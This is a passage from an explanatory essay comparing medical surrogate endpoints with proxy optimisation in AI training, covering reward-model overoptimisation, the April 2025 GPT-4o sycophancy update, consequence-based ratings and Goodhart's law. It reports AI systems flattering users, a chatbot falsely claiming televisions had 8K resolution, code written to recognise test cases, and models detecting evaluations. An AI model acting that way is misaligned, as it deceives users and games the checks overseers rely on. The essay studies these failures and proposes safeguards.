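Once the team adopts the rule, it runs A/B tests only on changes with eval results between −3.02 and +2.94 points. It launches changes above that range without ever learning how they affect customers. Accelerated approval still requires a confirmatory trial, but the purpose of this rule is to skip that step. If developers start to find changes that raise the judge's scores without helping customers, the changes with the largest eval gains may be worthless or harmful while the results of the remaining A/B tests look almost normal.

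Schultzberg simulated a case in which the relationship between eval gains and customer outcomes changed partway through, so that true eval gains beyond 2 points made outcomes progressively worse. The simulated team continued to launch about 19 of every 150 changes, but about 31% of the launches now brought no benefit or did harm, three times the promised maximum. A statistical alarm based on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

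The solution is to still run A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that pass the rule. Random choice matters because a team that audits only the changes it doubts learns little about the rest. When 40% of launches were audited, the alarm detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically after three or four rounds of launches, and bad launches after the break fell from 59 to 23 per simulation. A lower audit rate would also work but take longer. An audit doesn't have to delay a launch, because the company can release the change and keep a small random group of users on the old version for comparison.

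## 2016 to 2026: training AI on quick human judgments

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists five research problems that developers would have to solve to prevent accidents. Some arise because developers reward the wrong thing. Another arises when developers know what they want but can't practically check it often enough to train on it, as happens whenever the goal is an outcome that takes a long time to appear.

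Paul Christiano, one of the co-authors, later wrote about how to design rewards in that situation. An action can have effects for decades, which is too long to wait for each reward. The only real option he saw was for a human overseer to score each action immediately, based on its expected consequences. The overseer must then both predict the consequences and judge how good they would be, so the system learns to plan ahead only as well as the overseer can.

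Christiano suggested that the overseer look at an action's short-term consequences before scoring it. He also preferred comparing actions to scoring each one separately. If someone separately estimates how happy Alice will be in a year if she drinks coffee today and if she doesn't, the difference between the estimates is almost entirely noise. Asking which choice is better avoids some of that noise. He still expected a powerful system to find and exploit any flaws in the reward.

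His 2019 essay *What failure looks like* applies the worry to society as a whole. Trial and error can find messages that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether that vote would lead to the kind of society he wants. Christiano draws the same contrast between fewer reported crimes and less crime, and between reported life satisfaction and a good life. He argues that machine learning will widen the gap because it can search through many more strategies for reaching a measurable goal. He expects people to fix the proxies for a while, until the systems become too complicated for them to fix.

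The essay contains no data. There is some support from medicine for the idea that people shift their effort towards whatever is quick to measure, since private research funding has gone disproportionately to blood cancers, where surrogates are common. The prediction that people will lose the ability to correct their proxies is more speculative. Doctors did abandon several bad surrogates, but only after someone paid for trials that counted deaths or fractures.

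### From a rating to a trained chatbot

Developers adopted much of what Christiano described, including the comparisons. The usual procedure, as summarised in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), has three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to imitate examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers train the reward model on many thousands of such choices.
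3. The language model writes new answers, and an algorithm adjusts it so that those with high reward-model scores become more likely.

The standard formula turns the gap between two answers' scores into a prediction about the rater:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A gap of 1 means that 73% of raters should prefer A, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

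Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot for help with dividing fractions. One answer gives a full worked solution, and the other gives a hint and asks the pupil to try the next line. A rater reads both for a minute and picks the full solution. This rating, in step 2, does not measure the true outcome, which is what the pupil can do in six months. That outcome could have influenced the choice only through the rater's guess about how children learn, and the data record only which answer won. In step 3 the chatbot learns from a reward model's prediction of that choice. The reward model's score is therefore a surrogate for the rater's verdict, which is itself a surrogate for learning, much as cancer researchers use tumour response to predict progression and progression to predict survival.

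### Pushing a reward model too far

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how real quality changes as developers push a reward model's score higher. Researchers had often seen quality fall, but nobody had measured it carefully because that takes many expensive human comparisons.

Gao and colleagues therefore used a model in place of human judges. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which OpenAI had earlier trained on human choices, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they raised the smaller models' scores as far as they could while recording the gold score.

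They raised the scores in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model. The other, best-of-n, leaves the language model alone, has it write n answers and keeps the one the small reward model likes most. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's with a statistic called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly as n rises. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold scores followed these curves:

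best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The score starts at zero. The number α reflects how much the early improvement is worth, and β how quickly further pushing spoils it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance from the original model (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
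| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing the best of 60,000 answers with the small reward model is hardly better than choosing the best of four, although that model's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions at 60,000. Under the reinforcement learning formula, all the gains are gone once the model has moved about 2.7 times as far from its starting point as it had when the gains peaked.

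Larger reward models and more comparisons improved results and delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. A larger language model improved less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early, limiting the damage without improving the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

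Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may reward length itself, and the language model then writes answers far longer than any rater would want. Gao and colleagues had seen this in related experiments. Random errors in the scores would make the gains smaller than expected, but under ordinary assumptions they would not make the gold score fall. This distinction matters in later theorems about proxies.

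The study's true score came from a model, an acknowledged limitation, so in medical terms the experiment tested one surrogate against another, slightly slower one. The curves show how a copy of a judge departs from the judge, but not how the judge departs from what people want, for example when raters choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. Christiano and colleagues had seen a case of this in 2017, when people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball and it learned to look, from the camera's angle, as if it was grasping it.

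### Remedies since 2022

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with these methods. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. The paper again used a model as the judge, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to human-written ones. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

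One remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree, as in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists others, including retraining the reward model and merging several into one. The *Off-Policy Corrected* method repeatedly adjusts the reward model, without new ratings, to suit the answers the language model is currently writing. Its results kept improving after those of the standard method had stalled.

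Developers can also collect fresh human choices as training goes on. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might gain. If the language model covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by:

β × d × ln k

Four stages would give a score 2.4 times as high as a single stage would at the distance where the single stage peaks. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances simply add up. Gao and colleagues expect the calculation to fail if the stages become too short.

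Overoptimisation remains a problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, calls it the best-known challenge in reward modelling, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tells developers to check a finished system against human judgments not used in its training. This helps catch a reward model whose scores no longer match its raters' judgments. But a reward model that matched its raters perfectly would still score the full solution above the hint, if that is what people choose after reading for a minute.

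### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

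In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. ChatGPT's training combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful, and the weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had good reason to try it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also tend to approve of agreeable answers. The company believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

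OpenAI's evals generally looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evals required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched the update despite these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

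The A/B test was a weak check because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which were much the same as what the new training signal measured. A model that had learned to earn approval would do well on such a test whether or not it gave good advice. Doctors had the same problem in the 1980s when they prescribed encainide to suppress extra heartbeats, then ordered another heart recording and found fewer of them.

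Siding with the testers is easier in hindsight. The AI newsletter Interconnects points out that odd models are common during development and that their faults are very hard to pin down. A company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. OpenAI's new policy is to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the thumbs signal from those of the other changes. The episode is also weak evidence about slow outcomes, because staff recognised the fault within three days of ordinary use. As a remedy, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Ratings collected after a month would probably reveal flattery that people grow tired of, but they might miss advice that people never find out was bad.

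### Ratings given after the consequences

Christiano's suggestion that the overseer see some consequences before judging has had a direct test. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built an artificial shop in which a chatbot advises customers. Each customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three products or buys nothing. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask. The true outcome is a score:

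- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product does not meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8

The researchers trained chatbots on 10,000 comparisons, using a larger language model to play both the customer and the rater. When the rater judged the conversation as soon as it ended, satisfaction rose steadily through training while the true score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution. Training unintentionally rewarded such claims because customers who expect a good purchase give higher ratings.

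In the other version, a model simulated the purchase and told the rater how it had turned out before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and the true score rose together. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulated result does not depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so raising false hopes does not improve the chatbot's rating.

They then randomly assigned 200 people to one of the two kinds of chatbot. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy the product and again after learning whether it met the requirement. Buyers could return the product.

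| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the consequences | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

A company that ran an A/B test on immediate ratings could not have told these chatbots apart, and might have kept the worse one. At the individual level, people who gave higher immediate ratings tended to get better results from the chatbot trained on consequences, but there was no significant relation between the two for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. A developer who had checked the ratings on an honest chatbot would have found them a useful surrogate for results, but they would have lost that usefulness once the chatbot was trained on them.

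However, the shop is an easy case because the consequence is a fact in a table of product features, the researchers gave participants their requirement, and the delay was only minutes. To apply the method to tutoring, a developer would need a model that could simulate what a pupil will remember in six months. Training would reinforce any errors in that simulation. For example, if the simulator overrated long explanations, training would produce long explanations. Liang and colleagues accept that simple simulations may not be enough when the consequences unfold over many stages.

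### Practice problems and the exam

A large tutoring trial also measured both a fast and a slower outcome, although nobody trained a model on either. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 working paper that appeared in a journal in 2025. The trial ran in autumn 2023 in about fifty classrooms, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

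Pupils practised in one of three ways before taking a test without help. Knowledge at Wharton describes the groups: one used a chat program similar to ChatGPT, another used a version that drew on teachers' advice and gave hints instead of answers, and the control group had only ordinary resources such as the textbook. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results compared with the control group:

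| Group | Practice problems solved | Test without help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower score |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | no difference |

Among pupils who work alone, those who solve more practice problems presumably do better on the test. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by supplying the answers, so the pupils missed out on the practice. This is very close to the surrogate paradox. The hint-giving version did no harm, but pupils who used it learned no more than the control group, even though their practice scores were more than twice as high.

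A company that trained an AI tutor to maximise correct practice answers would reward the behaviour that harmed learning. Ratings from the pupils might not have helped, since those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. The test itself came soon after the practice, so the trial can't show what the pupils remembered months later.

Other research on AI and learning is more favourable. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which ChatGPT's hints and worked solutions led to gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% without help. ChatGPT's material did at least as well as that written by human tutors. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pooled studies of university students and found no significant difference in effects between short and long interventions,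 or between ways of measuring learning. The analysis could easily have missed small differences, but it gives no sign that gains generally vanish in longer studies. Bastani's result is best read as a warning about tools that do the work for the pupil.

### Chatbots and loneliness

Many people now talk to chatbots for company, and a developer could easily train for conversations that users enjoy and return to. Finding out whether these users end up lonelier takes longer. Researchers have tested this in several randomised trials and found small effects at most.

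*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Both groups did so on about 6.6 days a week, so the comparison was fair. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and after two. That could be good or bad, depending on whether they then met people.

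In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), about 1,000 people used different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks, some by text and some by voice. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But the participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the trial could not show how they would have done without one.

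*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), the most encouraging trial, tested a wellbeing app called Flourish on students at several universities. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but slightly faster among students given the app. Their sense of belonging also improved slightly more. The standardised effects were only 0.03 and 0.04, both of borderline statistical significance. The researchers suspect that the app helped because it urged students to do things with other people, such as expressing gratitude. An app designed to keep students talking to it might have made them lonelier.

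The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), suggests the opposite. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. Only 439 people (37%) answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for the dropouts statistically, but that can't make up for the lack of random assignment, so this is individual-level evidence of the kind that once favoured HDL.

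Together, the trials make a large effect over a few weeks unlikely, at least for the average user of the products tested. They can't rule out harm that builds slowly, or serious harm to a few people. They also compared products as released. Nobody has yet run the experiment needed to test Christiano's argument, which would randomise people to chatbots that differ only in the feedback used to train them and follow the users' wellbeing for a year.

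### When a quick check is enough

Quick judgments are often good. A bilingual reader can tell within a minute whether a translated paragraph is accurate, and someone who has just read a short article can judge a summary of it. In such cases the rater can see nearly everything that matters, and little of the value depends on later events. Training on ratings also improved early chatbots. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained on human choices, to those of a model more than a hundred times its size without that training. Those preferences were also quick judgments, but people who ask for a list and get one have received what they wanted. Gao's curves rise before they fall, so a developer who stops near the peak keeps the gain.

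In some tasks, the quick check directly measures the true outcome. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small, trusted program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. If the goal is a valid proof of that statement, passing the check achieves it, so a language model can train against the checker indefinitely without higher scores coming to mean worse proofs. People still have to make sure that the formal statement says what they meant. If they want an explanation that students can follow, the checker doesn't help, because it doesn't test whether a proof is readable.

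A program that passes a thousand software tests has done a thousand things correctly, but its users will give it inputs that nobody tested, and they may need to change it two years later. A model trained only to pass the tests can write code that recognises the test cases and fails on everything else. Developers can make that harder by hiding some tests or generating new ones, but passing them is still a surrogate for working in use.

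## 2018 to 2026: when maximising a proxy does harm, and how a drug differs from a trained model

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. People usually shorten Goodhart's law to the warning that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A developer can expect trouble from that warning, but can't tell what kind. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

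### Four ways a proxy breaks

They call the simplest mechanism regressional. An imperfect score is part quality and part error, so picking the highest score tends to mean picking a large error too. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a chatbot, and quality and error each vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-scoring version scores about 3.5 points above the mean, but its quality is only about 1.8 points above the mean. The developer gets less quality than the score suggested, but still much more than a version chosen at random would give on average.

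This reassurance depends on the errors following something like a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are much more common than that, selecting harder can become counterproductive. For example, suppose a score is exact except that one answer in 1,000 fools the grader and gets 10 extra points, whatever its quality. The best-scoring of 100 answers has an average quality of about 2.3, but the best-scoring of 1,000 averages only about 1.4. This is because a batch of 1,000 usually contains an answer that fools the grader and gets the highest score.

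In the extremal form, pursuing a high score produces cases where nobody has checked the relation between proxy and goal. The formula may be too simple to hold in those cases, or the world may work differently there. For instance, a wind gauge that reads too low above its design speed is a poor guide to storm damage. The very long answers that Gao and colleagues saw from overoptimised models are probably another example.

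In the causal form, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' grades by altering the records. The adversarial form involves another party with its own aims. In a story Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts a better documented case, in which Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran until the test ended.

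### Goodhart's law and the drug diagrams

Manheim and Garrabrant do not discuss Fleming and DeMets's four diagrams of how surrogates mislead. The two lists overlap less than one might expect.

| How the proxy breaks | Nearest drug diagram | Possible medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A: the surrogate does not lead to the outcome | Dalcetrapib raised HDL but did not prevent heart attacks |
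| Regressional | B, loosely: the surrogate covers one of several routes to the outcome | An antibiotic clears a bacterium from the gut but not the skin |
| Extremal | None | ACCORD, if pushing blood sugar down to normal did the harm |
| Adversarial | None | A company picks the surrogate that flatters its drug |

Diagram B is only a loose match. When a measure misses some of the causes of a goal, Manheim and Garrabrant treat those causes as extra error, which makes the regressional problem worse, but a drug that acts on only one route misses the others every time.

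That leaves diagrams C and D. In diagram C the surrogate misses a real benefit, as the laboratory test did with interferon gamma. Goodhart's law describes what happens when people pursue a high score, so it hardly applies to a good treatment with a low one. Diagram D, a direct harm from the drug, could perhaps go under the causal heading, because the CAST drugs changed the heart in a way that broke the link between extra beats and danger, though encainide would have been just as dangerous if it had been the first molecule anyone tried, with no search for a high score.

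The lists differ because a diagram describes one drug and stays the same however many molecules the company screened beforehand. Regressional and extremal failures get worse as the search widens or the score rises. A developer therefore has to ask what a change does that the score doesn't measure, and how many other changes the team tried before finding this one.

### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

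In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked what happens when a system maximises a proxy that covers only some of the things people care about. They assumed that resources are limited and that getting more of any good thing uses up some of those resources.

Under these assumptions, if the system settles on a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value. If one of those features were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy counts, and get a higher score, so the state would not have been the best one for the proxy.

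Their example is a company that recommends content and cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and limited attention means that their squares can add up to at most 100. The company can measure only the first two, so it maximises those. Suppose the four start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16, and that none can fall below zero. The company can first raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each without reducing the other two, which takes the total to 19.5. After that, it can raise them only by reducing diversity and wellbeing. Revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1.

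Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved a stronger result, in which the loss has no limit. It requires that a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that some feature outside the proxy can fall far enough. One concern in NeurIPS's published review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was how well the results apply to real systems.

### Neth's objections

The philosopher Sven Neth accepts the theorem about omitted features but disputes what follows from it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves remark that driving those features to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two good things, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. The true value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Neither can be negative, and resources impose the limit:

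2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The total value is highest when x and y are equal. Then 2^x = 10, so each is about 3.32 and the total is about 6.64. A system that maximises only x pushes y down to 0. Because 2^0 = 1, that leaves 2^x = 19, so x and the total value are both about 4.25.

Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. The table assumes that the system uses up spare resources before it cuts y.

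| Start (x, y) | Value at the start | Highest value on the way | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

Maximising the proxy does harm when the system starts from (3, 3). When it starts from (2, 2), people end up slightly better off than if it had done nothing, but they would have gained much more if it had stopped at x = 4. A floor of zero on y prevents disaster. If y could fall to −10, x would rise only to 4.32 and the total would be −5.68.

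The stronger theorem therefore shows only that proxies would be very harmful if things could get bad enough, and it doesn't establish whether things can get that bad. Neth also objects that the theorem's main condition excludes any measure of value with a lower bound. Proxies can surely do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things get.

He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state has more than the minimum of at least one feature the proxy omits. Maximising the proxy then never reaches a best state. In the example it falls short by 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, and Neth suggests comparing this loss with what it would take to find out and pursue what people really value. Actual Balance is stricter. It holds if at least one omitted feature is above its minimum today, and reducing that feature to its minimum would make things worse than they are now,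 whatever else improved. Maximising the proxy then eventually does worse than leaving things alone. In the example, Actual Balance holds if the current state is (3, 3) but not if it is (2, 2).

Actual Balance is easier to believe than the original condition, but if we assume that no gain in x could make up for losing y, we have already assumed much of what we are supposed to show. The condition is more useful as a question to ask about a particular product. For a tutoring chatbot, x could be the practice problems solved and y the thinking that pupils do for themselves. The Turkish high-school trial suggests that losing y can outweigh a gain in x. We can't tell from the theorem or Neth's conditions how soon the harm arrives.

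### Changing the proxy or stopping in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend replacing the proxy regularly, each time with one that covers what matters most at that moment. They prove that this helps if the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. Neth replies that choosing each new proxy requires measuring everything that matters, and people use proxies because they can't do that.

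His own, more modest suggestion is that people let the system maximise a proxy until they notice things getting worse, then stop it and look for a better proxy. He admits that the effects may be delayed, and that things may get worse for unrelated reasons. A randomised control group accounts for the unrelated reasons but not the delay. If pupils' losses show up after six months, for example, the training that caused them will have finished long before.

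Delay is more dangerous if the system is very capable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent with a fixed goal defined by outcomes will do worse than one that acts at random. An agent acting at random, such as an untrained robot that falls over, is useless but harmless. To make the goal safe, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results, much as Gao's curves peak at moderate optimisation pressure. The proof assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible strategy for its goal, so it describes a limit that systems may approach rather than any current chatbot.

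### Whether correlation is the right test

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, argued that a proxy should be judged by whether its next improvement will be matched by an improvement in the goal, given how hard people are already optimising the proxy. People usually defend a proxy by showing that it correlates with the goal, which the talk argued is the wrong test.

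The talk used the example of the Watt governor, which adjusts a steam engine's steam supply to match demand. A good governor keeps the engine's speed almost constant, so a record of the engine would show little correlation between speed and steam, even though the steam drives the engine. Neth's example shows the opposite error. Starting from (3, 3), increasing x by up to 0.58 points raises the total value by the same amount, so the two are perfectly correlated over that range. Increasing x any further lowers the total.

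This objection rules out individual-level association as a test. It weakens trial-level association less, because that already compares effects on the proxy with effects on the outcome. Even so, a high trial-level R² describes only changes that people have already tried, so it can't show that the next change, found by a harder search, will behave like them.

A proxy's correlation with the true reward is still useful when the trained model stays close to the original. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) shows that if the two correlate for the original model, training improves the true reward by at least an amount that depends on the proxy score minus a penalty for moving away from that model. A developer who maximises this lower limit avoids making the true reward worse. But the limit can be too low to help, because in some cases it never rises above zero even though a better model exists.

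### Where the drug comparison understates the danger

Drug companies also select on a surrogate when they screen many molecules and keep the one that raises HDL most. But that search ends before the large trial starts, whereas training keeps adjusting a model towards whatever raises the score. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives user ratings, benchmark scores and unit tests as examples of measures that models learn to exploit. According to an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, nobody has to understand the test and design a way around it, as Volkswagen's engineers did. A drug works the same way whether or not it is being tested, but the essay cites evidence that leading models can recognise when someone is evaluating them.

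This difference matters most when developers train on the proxy. Developers who only use it to choose among a few finished versions are in much the same position as a drug company.

Models also change every few months. Simvastatin is the same molecule today as in the 1994 trial, so the result still applies to it. If a developer releases a new model every three months, a six-month study of one version ends when that version is two releases behind. A speaker at an April 2026 conference described by Stanford Data Science saw a tension between staying competitive and staying statistically rigorous while the models keep changing. Medicine has a milder form of this problem. With progression-free survival in advanced colorectal cancer, for example, the change took years.

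Finally, AI has no agreed outcome comparable to deaths in a clinical trial. Researchers who study companion chatbots have to choose among loneliness, dependence, time spent with other people and several other outcomes, and they may disagree about whether a change, such as a stronger desire to connect with others, is good or bad. A company can then easily default to measuring how long people keep using the product. Medicine has the same difficulty with Alzheimer's disease and depression, so AI products are closer to those fields than to cardiology. Medical AI systems are an exception, because researchers can often judge them by what happens to patients.

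### Where it overstates the danger

An AI developer can randomise users with a software switch, so it can run far more trials than cancer researchers can. Measuring the outcomes that matter is still hard. A company records every click automatically, but it has to ask schools for exam results and users how their lives are going, and many won't answer.

A developer can also undo a change quickly. OpenAI reversed its sycophantic update within days, while lurbinectedin kept its disputed approval for years. This makes it reasonable to release a chatbot update on weaker evidence than a drug. But a rollback doesn't undo harm to people who have already used the software. A pupil who learned little algebra this term still has to catch up. A developer also can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

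Fast reversal therefore helps most when harm shows quickly, as it did with the flattery. It protects much less against the slow harms that make surrogates necessary.

### Safeguards that developers could borrow

#### Validation for each class of change

Doctors trust LDL as a surrogate for treatments that make the liver remove more of it, but not for hormones or torcetrapib. A developer could likewise validate a score separately for prompt changes, new training data and new models. Sigerson and colleagues distinguish between surrogate indices learned from past experiments and those learned from ordinary user records. Only the experiments show how effects on the surrogate relate to effects on the outcome.

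The main drawback is the time this takes. Schultzberg's simulations suggest that a team needs about 400 past changes to stay fairly reliably within its limit on bad launches. A developer that runs 100 long tests a year on one kind of change would need four years to collect that many, and the oldest would involve models it no longer uses. The weak point is still that a team may mix classes of change that nobody has thought to separate. A proposal in Issues in Science and Technology would give every major evaluation framework an expiry date, which would at least force developers to check old validations again.

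#### Provisional release with a dated study

Under a version of accelerated approval, a developer would release a product based on its fast measures, but would start a randomised study of the slow outcome before the release and set a deadline for its results. If the study failed or missed the deadline, the developer would withdraw the product. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) makes a related proposal to evaluate medical language models in stages based on the phases of clinical trials. It argues that even well-designed benchmarks leave some gaps between testing and real use.

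Regulators already have parts of this. The EU's AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after release and report serious incidents. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA has a "predetermined change control plan", in which a company states in advance what it may change and how it will validate each change. But Issues in Science and Technology cites a March 2026 report from NIST, the US standards agency, which found that monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before release.

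A follow-up study is expensive, and some users have to go without the product while it runs. Medicine also has a poor record of meeting deadlines for these studies, and an AI company could avoid them even more easily by replacing the product before each deadline, so that it never had to report a result. One solution is for the study to test something that outlasts a single version, such as the decision to train on users' thumbs ratings. Someone outside the company would also need the power to enforce the deadline.

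#### Random audits

The random audits that Schultzberg recommends for changes launched on an eval alone require few resources, but they can only detect harm in the outcome they measure. If a customer-service team counts the people who get in touch again within seven days, its audits will miss bad advice that does damage after a month. Audits may also miss rare harms, since each covers a limited number of users.

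#### Long-term held-out groups

A company could also keep a random group of users on an old version for a year or more while everyone else gets each update. Suppose a service with 100 million users holds back one in 1,000, or 100,000 people, and a tenth of them answer a wellbeing survey. If many more users of the current version answer the same survey, the comparison would have 90% power to detect a difference in average wellbeing of about 0.03 standard deviations, which is as small as the effects in the Flourish app trial.

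The company has to keep an old model running and give up whatever the updates would have earned from that group. It also has to decide which safety fixes the group should receive, and each fix makes the comparison harder to interpret. Some staff will object that it is unfair to withhold a better product, just as many doctors objected, before CAST, to giving heart patients a placebo. The objection is strong when the company withholds a fix for a known danger, but weak when it withholds an update whose long-term effects nobody has measured.

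People in the held-out group can also use a competitor's chatbot, which shrinks the difference between the groups, and those who answer the survey may differ from those who don't. Even a clear result applies to a year of updates combined. To find out which update caused the harm, the company would have to test the most likely ones separately and wait again for results.
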